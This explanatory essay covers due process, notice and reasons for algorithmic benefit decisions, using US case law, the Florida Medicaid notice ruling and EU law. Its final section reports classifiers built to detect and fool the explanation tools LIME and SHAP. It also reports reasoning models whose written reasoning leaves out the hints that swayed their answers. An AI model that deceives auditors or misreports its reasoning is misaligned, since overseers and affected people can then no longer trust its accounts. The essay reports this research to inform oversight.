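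Courts now apply this test to home care, as in Rosalind Bellin's case. Bellin, a Bronx resident now in her late 80s with several serious illnesses, asked for round-the-clock care in 2019. None of the three plans she approached offered more than eight hours a day. New York's rules didn't let her appeal against an offer, so she had to enrol, wait for the care to start, ask for more and appeal if the plan refused. She received 24-hour care in mid-July, after about six weeks on the eight-hour plan.

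The trial court held that Bellin had no protected interest, because an assessment that depended on a nurse's perspective had no predictable result. The Second Circuit disagreed. New York's regulations list the needs that qualify someone for 24-hour care, such as frequent help with walking, feeding or using the toilet. Two nurses might reach slightly different conclusions about the same person, but if she is found to qualify, neither the nurses nor the plan may refuse her the care. Bellin had also collected 108 state hearing decisions, in which officials consistently treated a plan's refusal as correct or incorrect, not as a choice the plan was free to make.

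The court ruled only on the choice between 24-hour and part-time care. It left open whether anyone has a protected interest in a particular number of hours, such as 14 a day instead of eight. Most disputes in the invented programme would be about the number of hours. The recipients could argue that the programme's rules tie hours to need, and that they were defending hours they already had, whereas Bellin was asking for more.

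The agency's own case for the model might help them. If the same answers always produce the same hours, it is hard to argue that the number is left to open-ended discretion. The agency could reply that the model's output binds nobody, since the vendor can change the software. That reply might defeat the claim to a protected interest, but the agency would have to admit that no rule fixes what anyone receives. A general weakness of the entitlement test is that it gives the least protection to people subject to the least constrained power.

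### Goldberg and the hearing before payments stop

By the time the Supreme Court heard the case, New York City had adopted a procedure for cutting off payments. A caseworker first discussed any doubts about eligibility with the recipient. If a supervisor agreed that the recipient was ineligible, the city sent her a letter giving its reasons. She then had seven days to ask a more senior official to review the file, and could send a written statement. If that official upheld the decision, payments stopped at once. She could have a full hearing afterwards and get the money back if she won.

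The recipients objected that they could not speak to the official who made the decision, or question witnesses, until their payments had stopped. Juan DeJesus, for example, had lost his payments for refusing drug counselling, although he said he did not use drugs. The outcome of a dispute like that may depend on whether an official believes him, and it is hard to judge from a letter whether someone is telling the truth.

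The Court held that the hearing had to come before welfare was cut off. It gave most weight to the risk that someone wrongly cut off would lose "the very means by which to live while he waits". It required the city to give timely notice with detailed reasons and to let the recipient present evidence in person, question opposing witnesses and bring a lawyer at their own expense. The person deciding had to be impartial, rely only on the rules and the evidence at the hearing, and state reasons. The Court did not require a full trial or a formal written opinion.

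Justice Black, dissenting, objected that the government would have to keep paying money it did not owe, sometimes to people who had obtained it by fraud and were too poor to repay it. The majority accepted that the state probably couldn't recover such payments, but thought the state could limit the cost by holding hearings promptly. The majority also thought the public had an interest in welfare being paid accurately and without interruption, so the recipient's interests conflicted with the state's less than Black suggested.

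### The three factors in Mathews v. Eldridge

Six years later, in *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court declined to extend *Goldberg* to disability benefits. A state agency had written to tell a disabled worker named Eldridge that he appeared to have recovered. He replied in writing that he had arthritis of the spine, not the back strain in his file, and that the agency already had enough evidence of his disability. The agency ended his benefits without a hearing. He could have asked for one afterwards, but the decision would have come more than a year after his benefits stopped.

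By six votes to two, the Court held that the later hearing was enough. In the opinion, which appears in full in the Social Security Administration's *SSR 76-23c* (1976), the Court set out the factors that judges still weigh:

1. the private interest that the decision affects;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will wrongly take that interest away, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
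3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative effort that those safeguards would require.

On the private interest, the Court noted that disability benefits did not depend on financial need, so a worker who lost them might have other income or could turn to welfare. On the risk of error, it thought that reports by doctors who had examined the worker were more reliable than the disputed personal facts in many welfare cases, and easier to answer in writing. Eldridge could also read his file and respond to the agency's tentative reasons before it decided. On the government's interest, the Court wrote that cost alone was not decisive, but that money spent protecting people who turn out not to qualify may come "out of the pockets of the deserving".

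The parties disagreed about how often the agency was wrong. Their figures ranged from a reversal rate of 3.3% overall to 58.6% for the reconsideration decisions that people appealed. The home-care vendor and the recipients' lawyer disagree in a similar way when they divide the same 300 errors by different totals. The Court considered such figures relevant but not decisive, partly because claimants could submit new evidence at any stage, so a reversal did not necessarily mean the first decision was wrong on the evidence then available. Reversals on appeal also don't show how often the agency was wrong about people who never appealed. Michigan's review of its automated fraud findings is more informative on this point because the agency rechecked its own cases.

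The Court also gave "substantial weight" to officials' good-faith judgement that their procedures were fair. An agency that uses a bought model has a weaker claim to this deference if its officials don't understand the model, because they can hardly have judged how often it would go wrong or which safeguard would catch the errors. Arkansas officials admitted that they didn't understand the model their agency used.

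Bellin established a protected interest but lost her case on these factors. The Second Circuit considered her interest meaningful but narrow, because she would receive part-time care while she waited and could have used an urgent route that gave a decision within 72 hours. Under the deadlines in force by the time of the ruling, the rule against appealing an offer would delay a decision on additional care by roughly two to seven weeks. An earlier appeal would have used the same kind of evidence and the same review process, so it would have corrected mistakes sooner without preventing any. It would have placed only a modest burden on the state, but the benefit would also have been modest. The court added that Bellin's case would have been much stronger if the urgent routes had existed only in theory.

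The home-care recipients fall somewhere between Eldridge and the people in *Goldberg*. They lose care they already rely on, and some could be left unable to wash or eat, although others would keep most of their hours. The evidence is less reliable than the medical reports in Eldridge's case, since the model uses a questionnaire that may leave out a change as important as a daughter moving away. These facts are good reasons for some form of review before a cut takes effect, though not necessarily for everything *Goldberg* required.

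### Working the balance for the home-care model

An overseer can use rough figures to see what the answer depends on, though judges do not put the three factors into a formula. Suppose a nurse could check each of the 2,000 cuts beforehand for $150, and a wrong cut costs the recipient $4,000 in lost care and its consequences.

| | If checks prevent 200 wrong cuts | If checks prevent 50 wrong cuts |
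|---|---|---|
| Cost of checking 2,000 cuts | $300,000 | $300,000 |
| Losses prevented | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| Net result | $500,000 gained | $100,000 lost |

The checks cover their $300,000 cost if they prevent 75 wrong cuts at $4,000 each, so the nurses would have to catch a quarter of the 300 errors. A high error rate doesn't by itself justify the checks, since 300 people have wrong cuts in both columns.

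How many errors the nurses catch depends largely on what information they can get. A nurse who reads the same questionnaire the model used might notice only typing mistakes and obvious contradictions, while one who calls the recipient could learn about the daughter. Bellin lost partly because the appeal she wanted would have added nothing new, so the agency's lawyers could make the same argument against a check that only repeated the model's work.

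Checking also takes time, during which the agency would keep paying for hours it was entitled to cut. In *Mathews*, the Court treated such payments as part of the government's burden. If the checks delayed all 1,700 correct cuts by a week, at $100 each, they would cost another $170,000. That would raise the total to $470,000 and the number of wrong cuts the nurses would have to prevent from 75 to 118, so preventing 200 would still be worthwhile.

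The $4,000 figure is the least reliable. It has to cover missed meals, falls and relatives who give up paid work, and the table counts a dollar lost by a disabled person as equal to a dollar saved by the state. An overseer who put the loss at $10,000 would approve the checks even if they prevented only 50 wrong cuts, avoiding $500,000 in losses. The arithmetic is most useful for finding out which estimate people disagree about.

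### Mashaw's objection

The 1,700 people whose cuts were correct count in this calculation only as an expense. The legal scholar Jerry Mashaw objected in 1976, soon after the decision, that weighing accuracy against cost leaves out the dignity of the people affected and the value of taking part in decisions about their own lives. A recipient whose cut is correct may still have good reason to want someone to explain it and listen to her answer, for instance so that she can plan which hours to give up. Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) quotes Mashaw's later remark that "Kafkaesque procedures take away the participants' ability to engage in rational planning".

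*Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* (2021) goes further and argues that nobody should induce vulnerable people to give up basic rights, even if they would be better off according to a utilitarian forecast. On that view, the agency couldn't justify withdrawing hearings by spending the savings on more hours of care.

This is a serious objection, but it doesn't show how much process is enough. Almost any procedure could be more respectful, and a recipient might well prefer an extra morning of help to a second hearing. Hearings can also be humiliating. A more workable approach would treat part of due process as a minimum that the agency may not trade away, and weigh costs only when deciding what to add. *Mathews* itself offers some support for this, since the Court described the essence of due process as notice of the case against a person and an opportunity to meet it. The agency would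 then owe all 2,000 people an explanation and a chance to answer, whether or not this prevented enough errors to justify the expense.

### When code combines a rule with a decision

US law has traditionally protected people differently depending on whether officials make a general rule or decide an individual case. In 1908 the Supreme Court held that Denver owed a hearing to property owners who faced a special tax because of their particular circumstances. In 1915 it held that officials owed no individual hearings over an across-the-board tax, since not everyone affected by a general rule can have a direct say in it. People affected by general rules rely instead on elections and, when modern agencies make the rules, on notice and comment.

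Citron argues that software makes rules and applies them to individuals at the same time, and can escape the protections that govern each. Programmers have to turn a legal rule into exact instructions and may change it in the process. The programmers who built Colorado's benefits system changed more than 900 rules. The system applied the altered rules although nobody had published them for comment, and people who lost benefits couldn't tell from the result that a rule had changed.

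Citron gives the example of a 60-year-old woman in Colorado who receives food stamps. After losing her flat, she stays with her sister for two weeks and then lives on the streets. Federal law counts people as homeless even while they stay in someone else's home for up to 90 days, and homeless people may qualify for larger allowances, but the system classifies her as not homeless. Her caseworker may have entered the facts wrongly, or a programmer may have written a rule that excludes anyone who stays with relatives. Caseworkers also had to record in the system whether a homeless person was a "beggar", which neither federal nor state policy required, and the answer might have affected the result. She needs a hearing if the facts are wrong, but if the rule is wrong, the public should have had a chance to comment on it. She can't tell which of the two is wrong, so she doesn't know what to ask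 for.

*Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) lists several sources of error that a right to challenge should cover. A system may have learned from poor data, or its code may misstate the law. The facts about one person may be wrong, or an official may misread a recommendation. A probabilistic system may also make some mistakes even when everyone uses it properly. An ordinary hearing works best for wrong facts about one person. If the code is wrong, a hearing officer who corrects only one person's result leaves everyone else with the same problem.

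A hearing may not help the person who asks for it. Citron expects hearing officers to have automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's answer even against contrary evidence. Courts usually disqualify an officer only for a personal or financial connection to the case, so this bias would not be grounds for removing one. An expert could explain the code and show where it went wrong, but Citron thinks a court applying *Mathews* would probably find this too expensive.

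Citron considers that a mistake, because the usual assumption about costs does not hold for software. If a court orders a longer hearing for one suspended pupil, schools must pay for longer hearings for every pupil suspended later. But once an expert finds a fault in a program, the agency can correct it for everyone at little further cost. Suppose an expert charges $60,000 to examine the home-care model for one recipient who stands to lose $4,000. The fee far exceeds her loss, but if the examination uncovers a fault behind 100 of the 300 wrong cuts, correcting it prevents $400,000 in losses this year and perhaps more in later years.

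The argument works only for faults that many cases share. If an expert discovers that a clerk mistyped one recipient's age, the discovery doesn't help anyone else. Corrections also need testing, since fixing one error can introduce another. These limits affect how often an agency should pay for an expert, but anyone weighing the cost of examining a model should still count everyone the model will assess.

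Citron also considers whether programming errors might fall outside due process. In *Parratt v. Taylor*, prison guards negligently lost materials that a prisoner had ordered by post, and the Supreme Court held that a claim for compensation was enough to satisfy due process because the state couldn't have foreseen the loss. Citron replies that software errors are so common that agencies can easily foresee them and provide safeguards beforehand.

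Her proposed "technological due process" would partly replace contests between opposing parties with an inquisitorial form of quality control, in which those responsible for the system look for errors themselves. This matters most for people who would never appeal. The older protections are still useful, though. In Arkansas, recipients successfully challenged the same algorithm under both, so both can still work when decisions are automated, if people can find out enough to use them.

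### What US courts have ruled so far

*What Do U.S. Courts Say About the Use of AI?* (The Regulatory Review, 2024) summarises the legal scholar Giulia Cusenza's analysis of 44 state and federal cases about governments' use of AI. The cases were all filed since 2010 and came mostly from the AI Litigation Database and the AIAAIC Repository. Judges decided them almost entirely on procedural grounds, especially due process. Cusenza derived six requirements for public bodies from the violations the judges found.

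| Requirement | What it would mean for the home-care agency |
|---|---|
| Notice and explanation | Tell each recipient why her hours fell, clearly enough for her to spot a mistake |
| Contestability | Offer a real appeal, with enough time, information and help to use it |
| Access to information | Let her see the data and technical details she needs to challenge the cut |
| Human oversight | Involve a person in the decision, or let her put her case to one before the cut takes effect |
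| Notice and comment | Follow rulemaking procedure if the system amounts to a legislative rule |
| Assessment | Test the system properly, involve the people affected and commission regular independent audits |

The two collections include only disputes that came to someone's attention, so the review cannot show how often automated systems violate due process. The emphasis on procedure may partly reflect what lawyers choose to argue. In *Chianne D. v. Harris*, Medicaid recipients in Florida alleged that their letters gave no reasons, a claim a judge can decide without learning how the software works. An agency that loses on such grounds can often improve its letters and keep the same model.

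Cusenza suggests that meeting the six requirements would shield a government's system from judicial review. That seems too optimistic, because a system could meet all six and still treat racial groups unequally. The Constitution also does not impose every requirement in every case. The duty of notice and comment usually comes from statutes, and Bellin lost even though New York gave her no right to appeal the plan's first offer. The list is more useful as a guide to where agencies have been losing than as a statement of what every court will require.

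### Decisions that due process does not cover

Some government decisions take away nothing that the law treats as the person's own. Suppose the state also gives out grants for wheelchair ramps, and officials may choose freely among the applicants. If a model ranked the applicants and rejected one because of a typing error, due process would probably not entitle her to a hearing. She could still complain of unconstitutional discrimination, but not simply of a mistake. A legislature can also cut everyone's home-care hours by a tenth without hearing from each recipient, because the cut is a general rule.

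The larger gap concerns private companies. If an insurer bought the home-care model and wrongly cut a customer's hours, she could suffer the same harm as a recipient of the state programme, but she would have to rely on her contract and whatever statutes applied. Laws against discrimination cover many private decisions, but an employer can obey them and still reject an applicant because of a mistake about her.

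The best reason to extend similar duties to companies is that some people depend on them just as heavily. An applicant rejected by several employers that use the same vendor's software has little chance to go elsewhere, and the vendor knows far more than she does about why she was rejected. Contracts may not help, since the company usually writes them. *Inalienable Due Process in an Age of AI* describes a "contractual creep toward automated adjudication", and a customer who needs the service may have to accept such terms. Citron's argument about costs also applies to private software, because correcting one fault can help every later customer or applicant.

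Such duties have some precedent. US law already entitles people to the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit, and lets them dispute errors in their credit reports. The EU's restrictions on automated decisions apply to companies as well as public bodies.

On the other hand, a company doesn't tax people or claim to govern them, and nobody is entitled to a particular job. Employers and customers also have a legitimate interest in choosing whom to deal with, and a duty to justify every refusal would restrict that choice. When people have real alternatives, switching providers may be quicker than any appeal. If procedures are expensive, companies might also advertise fewer jobs or refuse riskier borrowers without considering them.

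The pymetrics records include roughly 1.76 million applications that the models did not recommend. Checking each one at the home-care programme's price of $150 would have cost about $263 million over four years. Very few of the checks would have led to a job, because employers had far more applicants than places.

This is a strong argument against giving every rejected applicant a hearing like the one in *Goldberg*, but a much weaker one against smaller duties. Because pymetrics reused game results, letting an applicant report a technical fault and play again could have spared her several wrong rejections with little added burden. A legislature could require any company whose software screens job applicants to offer this. It could require human review before a decision takes effect only in cases like the insurer's, where a mistake could leave someone without care and with nowhere else to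 go.

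## Giving notice and reasons

A right to respond to a decision is of little use to people who don't know what they are responding to. Most appeals begin with a letter, and many people decide from the letter alone whether to appeal. Adequate notice lets the reader learn what the agency decided and about whom, see the facts and the rule behind the decision, find an error in either, and appeal before she loses something she can't easily get back. A letter can be accurate and easy to read without doing all of this.

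### Two letters about the same cut

Suppose the home-care agency plans to cut Ruth Hall's care from 30 hours a week to 20. Its records show that she gets out of bed without help, which she hasn't managed since the winter. It might send her this:

> Your Home Care benefits will change on 1 July because assessment results do not support the current level of service. This action complies with programme rules. You have the right to appeal. You may have to repay benefits if you lose.

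She can't tell from this whether her hours are going up or down. The agency could instead write:

> We plan to cut your home care from 30 hours a week to 20 on 1 July. This decision is about you, Ruth Hall, and nobody else in your home. We used a computer model that predicts, from the answers you gave on 3 May, how many hours a nurse would have awarded you in the past. It predicted 20. Under Rule 12, we cut care when the prediction is at least four hours below what a person receives now. The two answers that lowered your prediction most were that you get out of bed without help and that you have not fallen in six months. If you do need help to get out of bed, the prediction is 27 hours and we will not cut your care. The model does not consider whether relatives help you. If an answer is wrong, or we have missed something, you can call Dana Ortiz, a nurse who can change this decision. If you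 ask for a hearing by 30 June, you will keep 30 hours until the hearing is over, and you will not have to repay us for them unless you committed fraud. We enclose all your answers, Rule 12 and the address of a free legal service.

| What the longer letter adds | What Mrs Hall can do with it |
|---|---|
| Both numbers of hours, the date and the person affected | Know that she will lose ten hours a week, and when |
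| The model's prediction and the agency's rule, given separately | Dispute the prediction, or ask whether the agency followed Rule 12 or ever properly adopted it |
| The answers that mattered most | See that the one about getting out of bed is wrong |
| The result if that answer changes | Judge that the mistake is worth an appeal |
| What the model leaves out | Explain that her daughter has moved away |
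| A named person with power to correct the decision | Avoid telling her story to people who can't help |
| The deadline, and what happens to her care and her money meanwhile | Appeal without fearing a bill |

The longer letter takes more effort to read, so the decision comes in its first sentence. A reader could also use the letter to work out which answer would let her keep her hours, but the agency can check answers such as whether a person gets out of bed. The bigger difficulty is that the agency can write this letter only if it has kept a record of the calculation and has given Dana Ortiz the power to correct it.

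### How Florida's software lost its reasons

Florida's Medicaid notices were many times longer than the short letter but had most of the same faults. During the COVID-19 pandemic, federal law had kept nearly everyone enrolled. When the state resumed its eligibility checks, it reviewed more than four million people in a year. Almost 498,000 lost Medicaid because of their income and had not got it back by March 2024. Five people sued in *Chianne D. v. Harris*, on behalf of everyone whose letter left out the income the state had counted or the income limit it had applied. After a six-day trial, Judge Marcia Morales Howard of the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida ruled for them on 6 January 2026. The court's 273-page *Findings of Fact & Conclusions of Law* (2026) describe in unusual detail how the letters came about.

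The software used fixed rules and no machine learning. Its core was a 1991 mainframe, one of 28 linked applications. A caseworker checked or entered a family's details. For each person, the software worked out whose income counted, added it up and compared it with the limit for that person's category, such as child or parent. Anyone over the limit was then assessed for Medically Needy, a programme that pays only after a family has run up a set amount of medical bills that month.

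When the second test began, the software deleted the first calculation, including the income limit and the automatically generated reason that the household's income was too high. The decision was easy to explain, because the software had only compared the household's income with the limit. The caseworker was supposed to put the reason back by choosing from a list of codes. Overnight, another program inserted the standard wording for each code into templates and combined all the day's decisions about a household into one letter. Caseworkers did not see the letters before they went out.

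The codes made the problem worse. The department let caseworkers tell families who had moved to Medically Needy that they were "receiving the same type of assistance from another program", although its own officials testified that the assistance was not the same type. Caseworkers received little training in the codes and had a target of 400 to 600 cases a month. A senior official explained that "sometimes your fingers do the talking". The legal citations came from another table, which matched the code for excess income to a regulation about cash assistance. Some letters had a row of Xs where the citation should have been. None of the letters gave the household's size, the income counted or the income limit.

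Chianne D., whose young daughter has cystic fibrosis, received an eleven-page notice about her family. Page two listed all four family members as ineligible for Medicaid, but page seven listed her newborn son as eligible. Page eight ended coverage for her and her daughter, and the only reason given was the one about assistance from another program. She sat up late writing down a question about every item. Over several phone calls, one agent told her that the coverage would continue for another year, and another told her that her income was too high for the baby to qualify, even though his Medicaid was still open.

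She did understand that her coverage was ending, that the state thought her income was too high and that she could ask for a hearing. Under a looser standard, that might have been enough. But her income should not have mattered. A recurring software fault had ended her coverage as a new mother after two months instead of twelve and moved her into a category with an income limit. The reason she had understood gave her nothing to challenge, and she withdrew her appeal. Her lawyers later told her that she was still eligible, and the state restored her coverage three months after ending it.

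Errors in other families' cases would have been easier to see if the letters had given the numbers the state used. Kimber Taylor had reported no income because she was on unpaid maternity leave, but the caseworker used older earnings from an outside database. For a child identified as A.V., the state counted six people in the household instead of eight, which lowered the monthly income limit from $6,110 to $4,868. It also counted $6,457 of income, while her parents had reported $4,727. Correcting the household size alone would not have made her eligible, because the counted income was above either limit, so a parent needed both figures to see what had gone wrong. A specialist from the state's own Medicaid policy unit testified that he couldn't tell from the letter, the online account or the website why the department had found A.V. ineligible.

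### What the court required

Florida argued that people could get the missing information elsewhere. In April 2024, callers to the state's call centre asked for a human agent in about 1.38 million calls, and 32% of those calls reached one. The system disconnected more than half before they could join a queue. Online accounts gave no reasons beyond those in the letters. A community worker with a master's degree needed months, and help from colleagues and a lawyer, to learn how to use the table of income limits and the policy manual. Until October 2023, the letters also warned that anyone who lost a hearing would have to repay benefits, which was not the state's policy for Medicaid. Taylor decided against a hearing because of that warning.

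The state also described the errors shown at trial as four cases out of four million, but its hearing records suggest there were many more. Of 11,134 hearing requests over about 13 months, nearly half led to some change in the person's eligibility, mostly after a supervisor reviewed the case again and before any hearing. These figures leave out people who never appealed, and someone who can't find an error in her letter has little reason to appeal.

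Nobody disputed that Medicaid benefits are property protected by due process. The court judged the letters by a test from *Mullane v. Central Hanover Bank & Trust Co.* (1950), which the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, applies to notice. Under this test, a notice must be reasonably calculated, in all the circumstances, to tell people what is happening and let them object. It doesn't have to be ideal, and the court considers whether recipients as a whole could use it, so one person's misunderstanding isn't enough to make it inadequate. The court still gave heavy weight to the risk of error, which is also one of the *Mathews* factors. According to *Case Explainer* (Avery, DeBriere and colleagues, 2026), a summary by lawyers on the winning side, the judge found "a significant risk of error" throughout the process and wrote that the notices "border on the incomprehensible".

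According to Avery and colleagues, Florida's letters must now give the decision, the people it applies to, and enough detail for them to assess whether it is right. In an income case, that means the household's size, the income counted, the person's category, any change of category with an explanation, and the income limit. Florida may not end this group's Medicaid on income grounds until it corrects the letters. It also had 60 days to send new notices to people who had received defective ones. The judge declined to restore everyone's coverage, because some people were over the limit, but those without coverage could seek reinstatement while they appealed.

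Florida's most practical objection was cost. Deloitte, which maintains the software, estimated that adding the income and the limit would take more than 12,000 hours of work, about as many as its contract allows in a year. Most of that time would be spent saving data that the software deletes. But the system still held the household size and the total income, and the department had never asked how long it would take to print those. A smaller repair, which keeps the code for excess income from disappearing, took a month and just over 500 hours. Agencies that buy new systems can avoid most of this work by storing each calculation from the start.

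Florida appealed and asked for the order to be suspended in the meantime, but the Eleventh Circuit refused on 1 April 2026. The state therefore had to send people without coverage corrected notices by 1 May or reinstate them, according to *Eleventh Circuit Update in Florida Medicaid Notice Case* (Florida Health Justice Project, 2026), a statement from the plaintiffs' side. Florida's lawyers set out the state's case on 17 April in *Appellants' Opening Brief* (Bardos, Moore and Lukis, 2026). Refusing to suspend an order does not settle whether the order was right, so the appeal could still change what Florida must do.

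The reasoning also applies to machine learning because the court asked what a recipient could do with her letter, and that question doesn't depend on how the software reached its result. The requirements for the letter's contents are harder to apply. A parent can compare her income with a limit, but Mrs Hall can't check a prediction built from dozens of weighted answers in the same way, so her letter also needs to include the answers that mattered most and what the result would be if one of them changed. The agency would also have to save the version of the model it used, or it might be unable to reproduce her prediction after the vendor's next update.

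### When the formula is secret

Florida's rules were public, even if few people could follow them. In other cases, an agency or vendor has refused to reveal the rule, and US courts have responded differently.

Idaho used a formula to set annual care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities. When budgets fell in 2011, the state didn't explain why in its letters and called the formula a trade secret. In *K.W. v. Armstrong*, a federal judge ordered better notices, and the appeals court upheld that order in 2015. The lawsuit also led the state to disclose the formula, so experts could examine it. The state had built it from a small set of past cases after discarding most of its records as incomplete or faulty. In 2016 the judge held that the formula was too unreliable to satisfy due process, a problem that better notices alone would not have fixed. The state later agreed to develop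 a new formula.

The Houston school district used scores from a private company, SAS, to help decide which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated each teacher's effect on pupils' test results. SAS kept its code secret, so teachers could not reproduce their scores or check them for mistakes. The district told teachers it couldn't simply correct one score, because doing so might change everyone else's. In 2017 a federal judge let the teachers' procedural due process claim go to trial, but not their other constitutional claims. He accepted that SAS could keep its code secret, but reasoned that the district might then have to stop using the scores to dismiss people. The district settled, promising not to dismiss teachers based on scores they couldn't verify, so the claim never went to trial.

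A Wisconsin court sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after seeing a report that included COMPAS scores, which rated him a high risk for reoffending. The company behind COMPAS would not disclose how it weighted the factors in the scores. Loomis challenged his sentence and lost. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed sentencing courts to consider the scores, as long as the scores did not determine whether someone went to prison or for how long. Reports that include the scores must now warn judges, among other things, that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about how COMPAS classifies minority offenders.

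Much of the difference comes from how heavily each decision depended on the score. Idaho's formula set the budget, and Houston's teachers could lose their jobs over their scores, whereas the sentencing judge in Wisconsin gave other reasons and said he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. The courts also disagreed about how much a person needs to check. The Wisconsin court thought it important that Loomis could verify his own answers and the public records used in the score, but a Houston teacher could not verify a score at all without the calculation. The evidence differed too. The Idaho plaintiffs were able to show that the formula was unreliable, but only after they had seen it.

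The Wisconsin court's solution is the least convincing. A warning that a score may mislead might make a judge more cautious, but it doesn't help a defendant discover whether his own score is wrong. Checking the inputs would not have revealed a mistake in the weights. And a judge who sees "high risk" beside a list of other reasons may not know how much the score affected how he read them. But a rule that excluded every method nobody can fully explain might also exclude a probation officer's hunch, which courts have long heard.

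The home-care model is closer to the systems in Idaho and Houston, because its prediction decides the cut. Its vendor may have a commercial interest in keeping rivals from copying its code. But the vendor can protect its code without hiding a person's answers, her prediction or the effect of changing one answer, and a court can let experts inspect the code under a confidentiality order. If the vendor won't allow even that inspection, the agency should buy a different model. The agency has much more power to insist on access before it signs the contract than after a recipient sues.

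### Nebraska's pending case

A newer dispute concerns a system much like the invented one. In 2025 Nebraska began using an assessment called interRAI to set levels of support for people with disabilities. Flatwater Free Press' *Benefits slashed* reports that the assessment lowered funding levels for nearly 600 people. One man, who for 20 years had qualified for one-to-one help at his day programme, now sat and watched while others went bowling. The state was also trying to clear a long waiting list, and 717 more people had gained access to services since the change. Those gains matter in judging the policy as a whole, but they don't show whether the state correctly assessed each person whose funding fell.

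In *Bessey v. Nebraska Department of Health and Human Services*, Nicholas Bessey, who has developmental disabilities, is challenging a system that uses an algorithm to cut home care for many people, according to Legal Aid of Nebraska's *Nebraskan with Disabilities, Backed by Four Nonprofits, Sues State* (2026). This description comes from his side and remains an allegation. In March 2026, Bestul, Gaughan and Mutehart's *First Amended Petition for Review of an Administrative Agency Decision* (2026) asked a state court to review the decision about his services, declare the parties' rights and issue an injunction. The court had not ruled on those requests when his lawyers announced the case in May.

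The choice of court can matter as much as the quality of a notice. A Nebraska woman sued in federal court for herself and a proposed class of more than 22,000 people, claiming that the state had ended their Medicaid without adequate notice. Nebraska Appleseed's *8th Circuit Court of Appeals Upholds Dismissal of Nebraska Medicaid Enrollee’s Lawsuit* reports that the appeals court held the state immune from the suit, with one judge dissenting. The court did not consider whether the notices were adequate, the question on which Florida's recipients won.

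### Explaining a model, explaining a decision and justifying a rule

People who ask for "an explanation" may want different things. Explaining a model means describing how it generally turns inputs into results. Explaining a decision means showing why one person got a particular result. Justifying a rule means showing why the agency should use its chosen target, inputs and threshold.

An agency can do one of these well and fail at the others. The home-care vendor could publish all its code without Mrs Hall learning that the answer about getting out of bed had reduced her care by seven hours. Her letter explains the decision well, but doesn't show why the hours nurses used to award are a good guide to what she needs. If nurses had routinely given too little care to people in group B, the model could repeat their mistake even if the agency explained each result accurately.

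A letter is the right place to explain a decision, because the facts differ from one person to the next. The agency can justify Rule 12 once, in the public record of the rule's adoption, and refer to that record in every letter. Recipients are least able to use an explanation of the model, such as a general description of the agency's software. Auditors and expert witnesses need that explanation, in far more technical detail than most recipients would want.

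### What European law requires

European courts and legislators have moved towards requiring explanations of automated decisions. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people subject to certain automated decisions a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". For years, lawyers disagreed over whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual decision.

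The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025 in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The court held that she was entitled to know, in a concise and intelligible form, the procedure and principles actually applied to her data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, but an explanation of how far different data would have changed the result, like the one in Mrs Hall's letter, might be.

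The court also ruled that a company that wants to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to a regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. National law can't automatically exclude access whenever a company claims a trade secret. This is a better arrangement than Wisconsin's, because someone other than the company sees the information before deciding whether it must stay secret. The process may be slow, though, and a regulator needs staff who can understand what they receive.

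The GDPR right mainly covers decisions based solely on automated processing. In 2023 the Court of Justice narrowed one gap by treating a credit score as a decision in itself if a lender draws strongly on it. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, also covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most kinds of high-risk system, even when an official makes the final choice. The person affected can ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right, and it doesn't oblige the deployer to justify the rule it applied.

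Both rights also depend on someone asking. A recipient who doesn't suspect an error, or is too ill to write, may never receive an explanation. Florida must now put the household's size and income in the first letter, which protects people who would not have asked.

A Dutch case shows what a court can do when the people affected by a system don't know about it. SyRI (System Risk Indication) combined data from many public bodies to flag people who might be committing benefit or tax fraud. The government did not publish the risk model or its indicators, partly because it feared fraudsters would adapt, and it did not automatically tell people they had been flagged. In February 2020, The Hague District Court held that the law behind SyRI violated the right to private life in the European Convention on Human Rights. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim, but found the system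 too opaque for anyone, including the court itself, to verify. The government had used SyRI in poorer neighbourhoods, and the court could not rule out that it was discriminating.

SyRI's flags led to investigations but did not by themselves take away anyone's benefits. A letter to each person flagged might have helped some of them, but it would not have justified the law. The case for secrecy is also strongest in fraud control, because warning someone could help them hide evidence. That is a reason to delay notice until an investigation ends, and to keep some indicators from the public while letting independent reviewers examine them. It is a weak reason for secrecy in home care, where the agency wants people to correct their answers.

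### Whether the explanation is true

An explanation can be clear and still misdescribe what the model did. In 2020 Dylan Slack and colleagues built classifiers that relied on race to decide real cases. Two popular explanation tools, LIME and SHAP, work by feeding a model slightly altered cases and measuring how its output changes. These classifiers detected the altered cases and relied on harmless factors for them, so the tools often attributed the real decisions to those factors too. This required deliberate deception, which is probably rare, but an overseer can't assume that a vendor's explanation tool would expose it.

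Language models raise the same problem without anyone intending it. A 2025 study led by Yanda Chen at Anthropic tested models that write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers added hints about the answer to questions and looked at the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39%. In the rest, the written reasoning left out something that had affected the answer. Newer models may do better, and test questions with planted hints differ from benefit decisions, but the result is still a good reason to check a model's own account of a decision before accepting it.

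The home-care agency should take the reasons in its letters from the recorded calculation and use a language model, if at all, only for the wording. A language model would write more readable letters than Florida's templates, but given Mrs Hall's answers and her 20 hours, it could produce a fluent paragraph attributing the cut to her not having fallen, when her answer about getting out of bed had mattered more. The agency can test the statement about 27 hours by changing the relevant answer and running the home-care model again. The test is reliable only if the agency runs the same version it used for the decision and the changed answer is realistic given her other answers.

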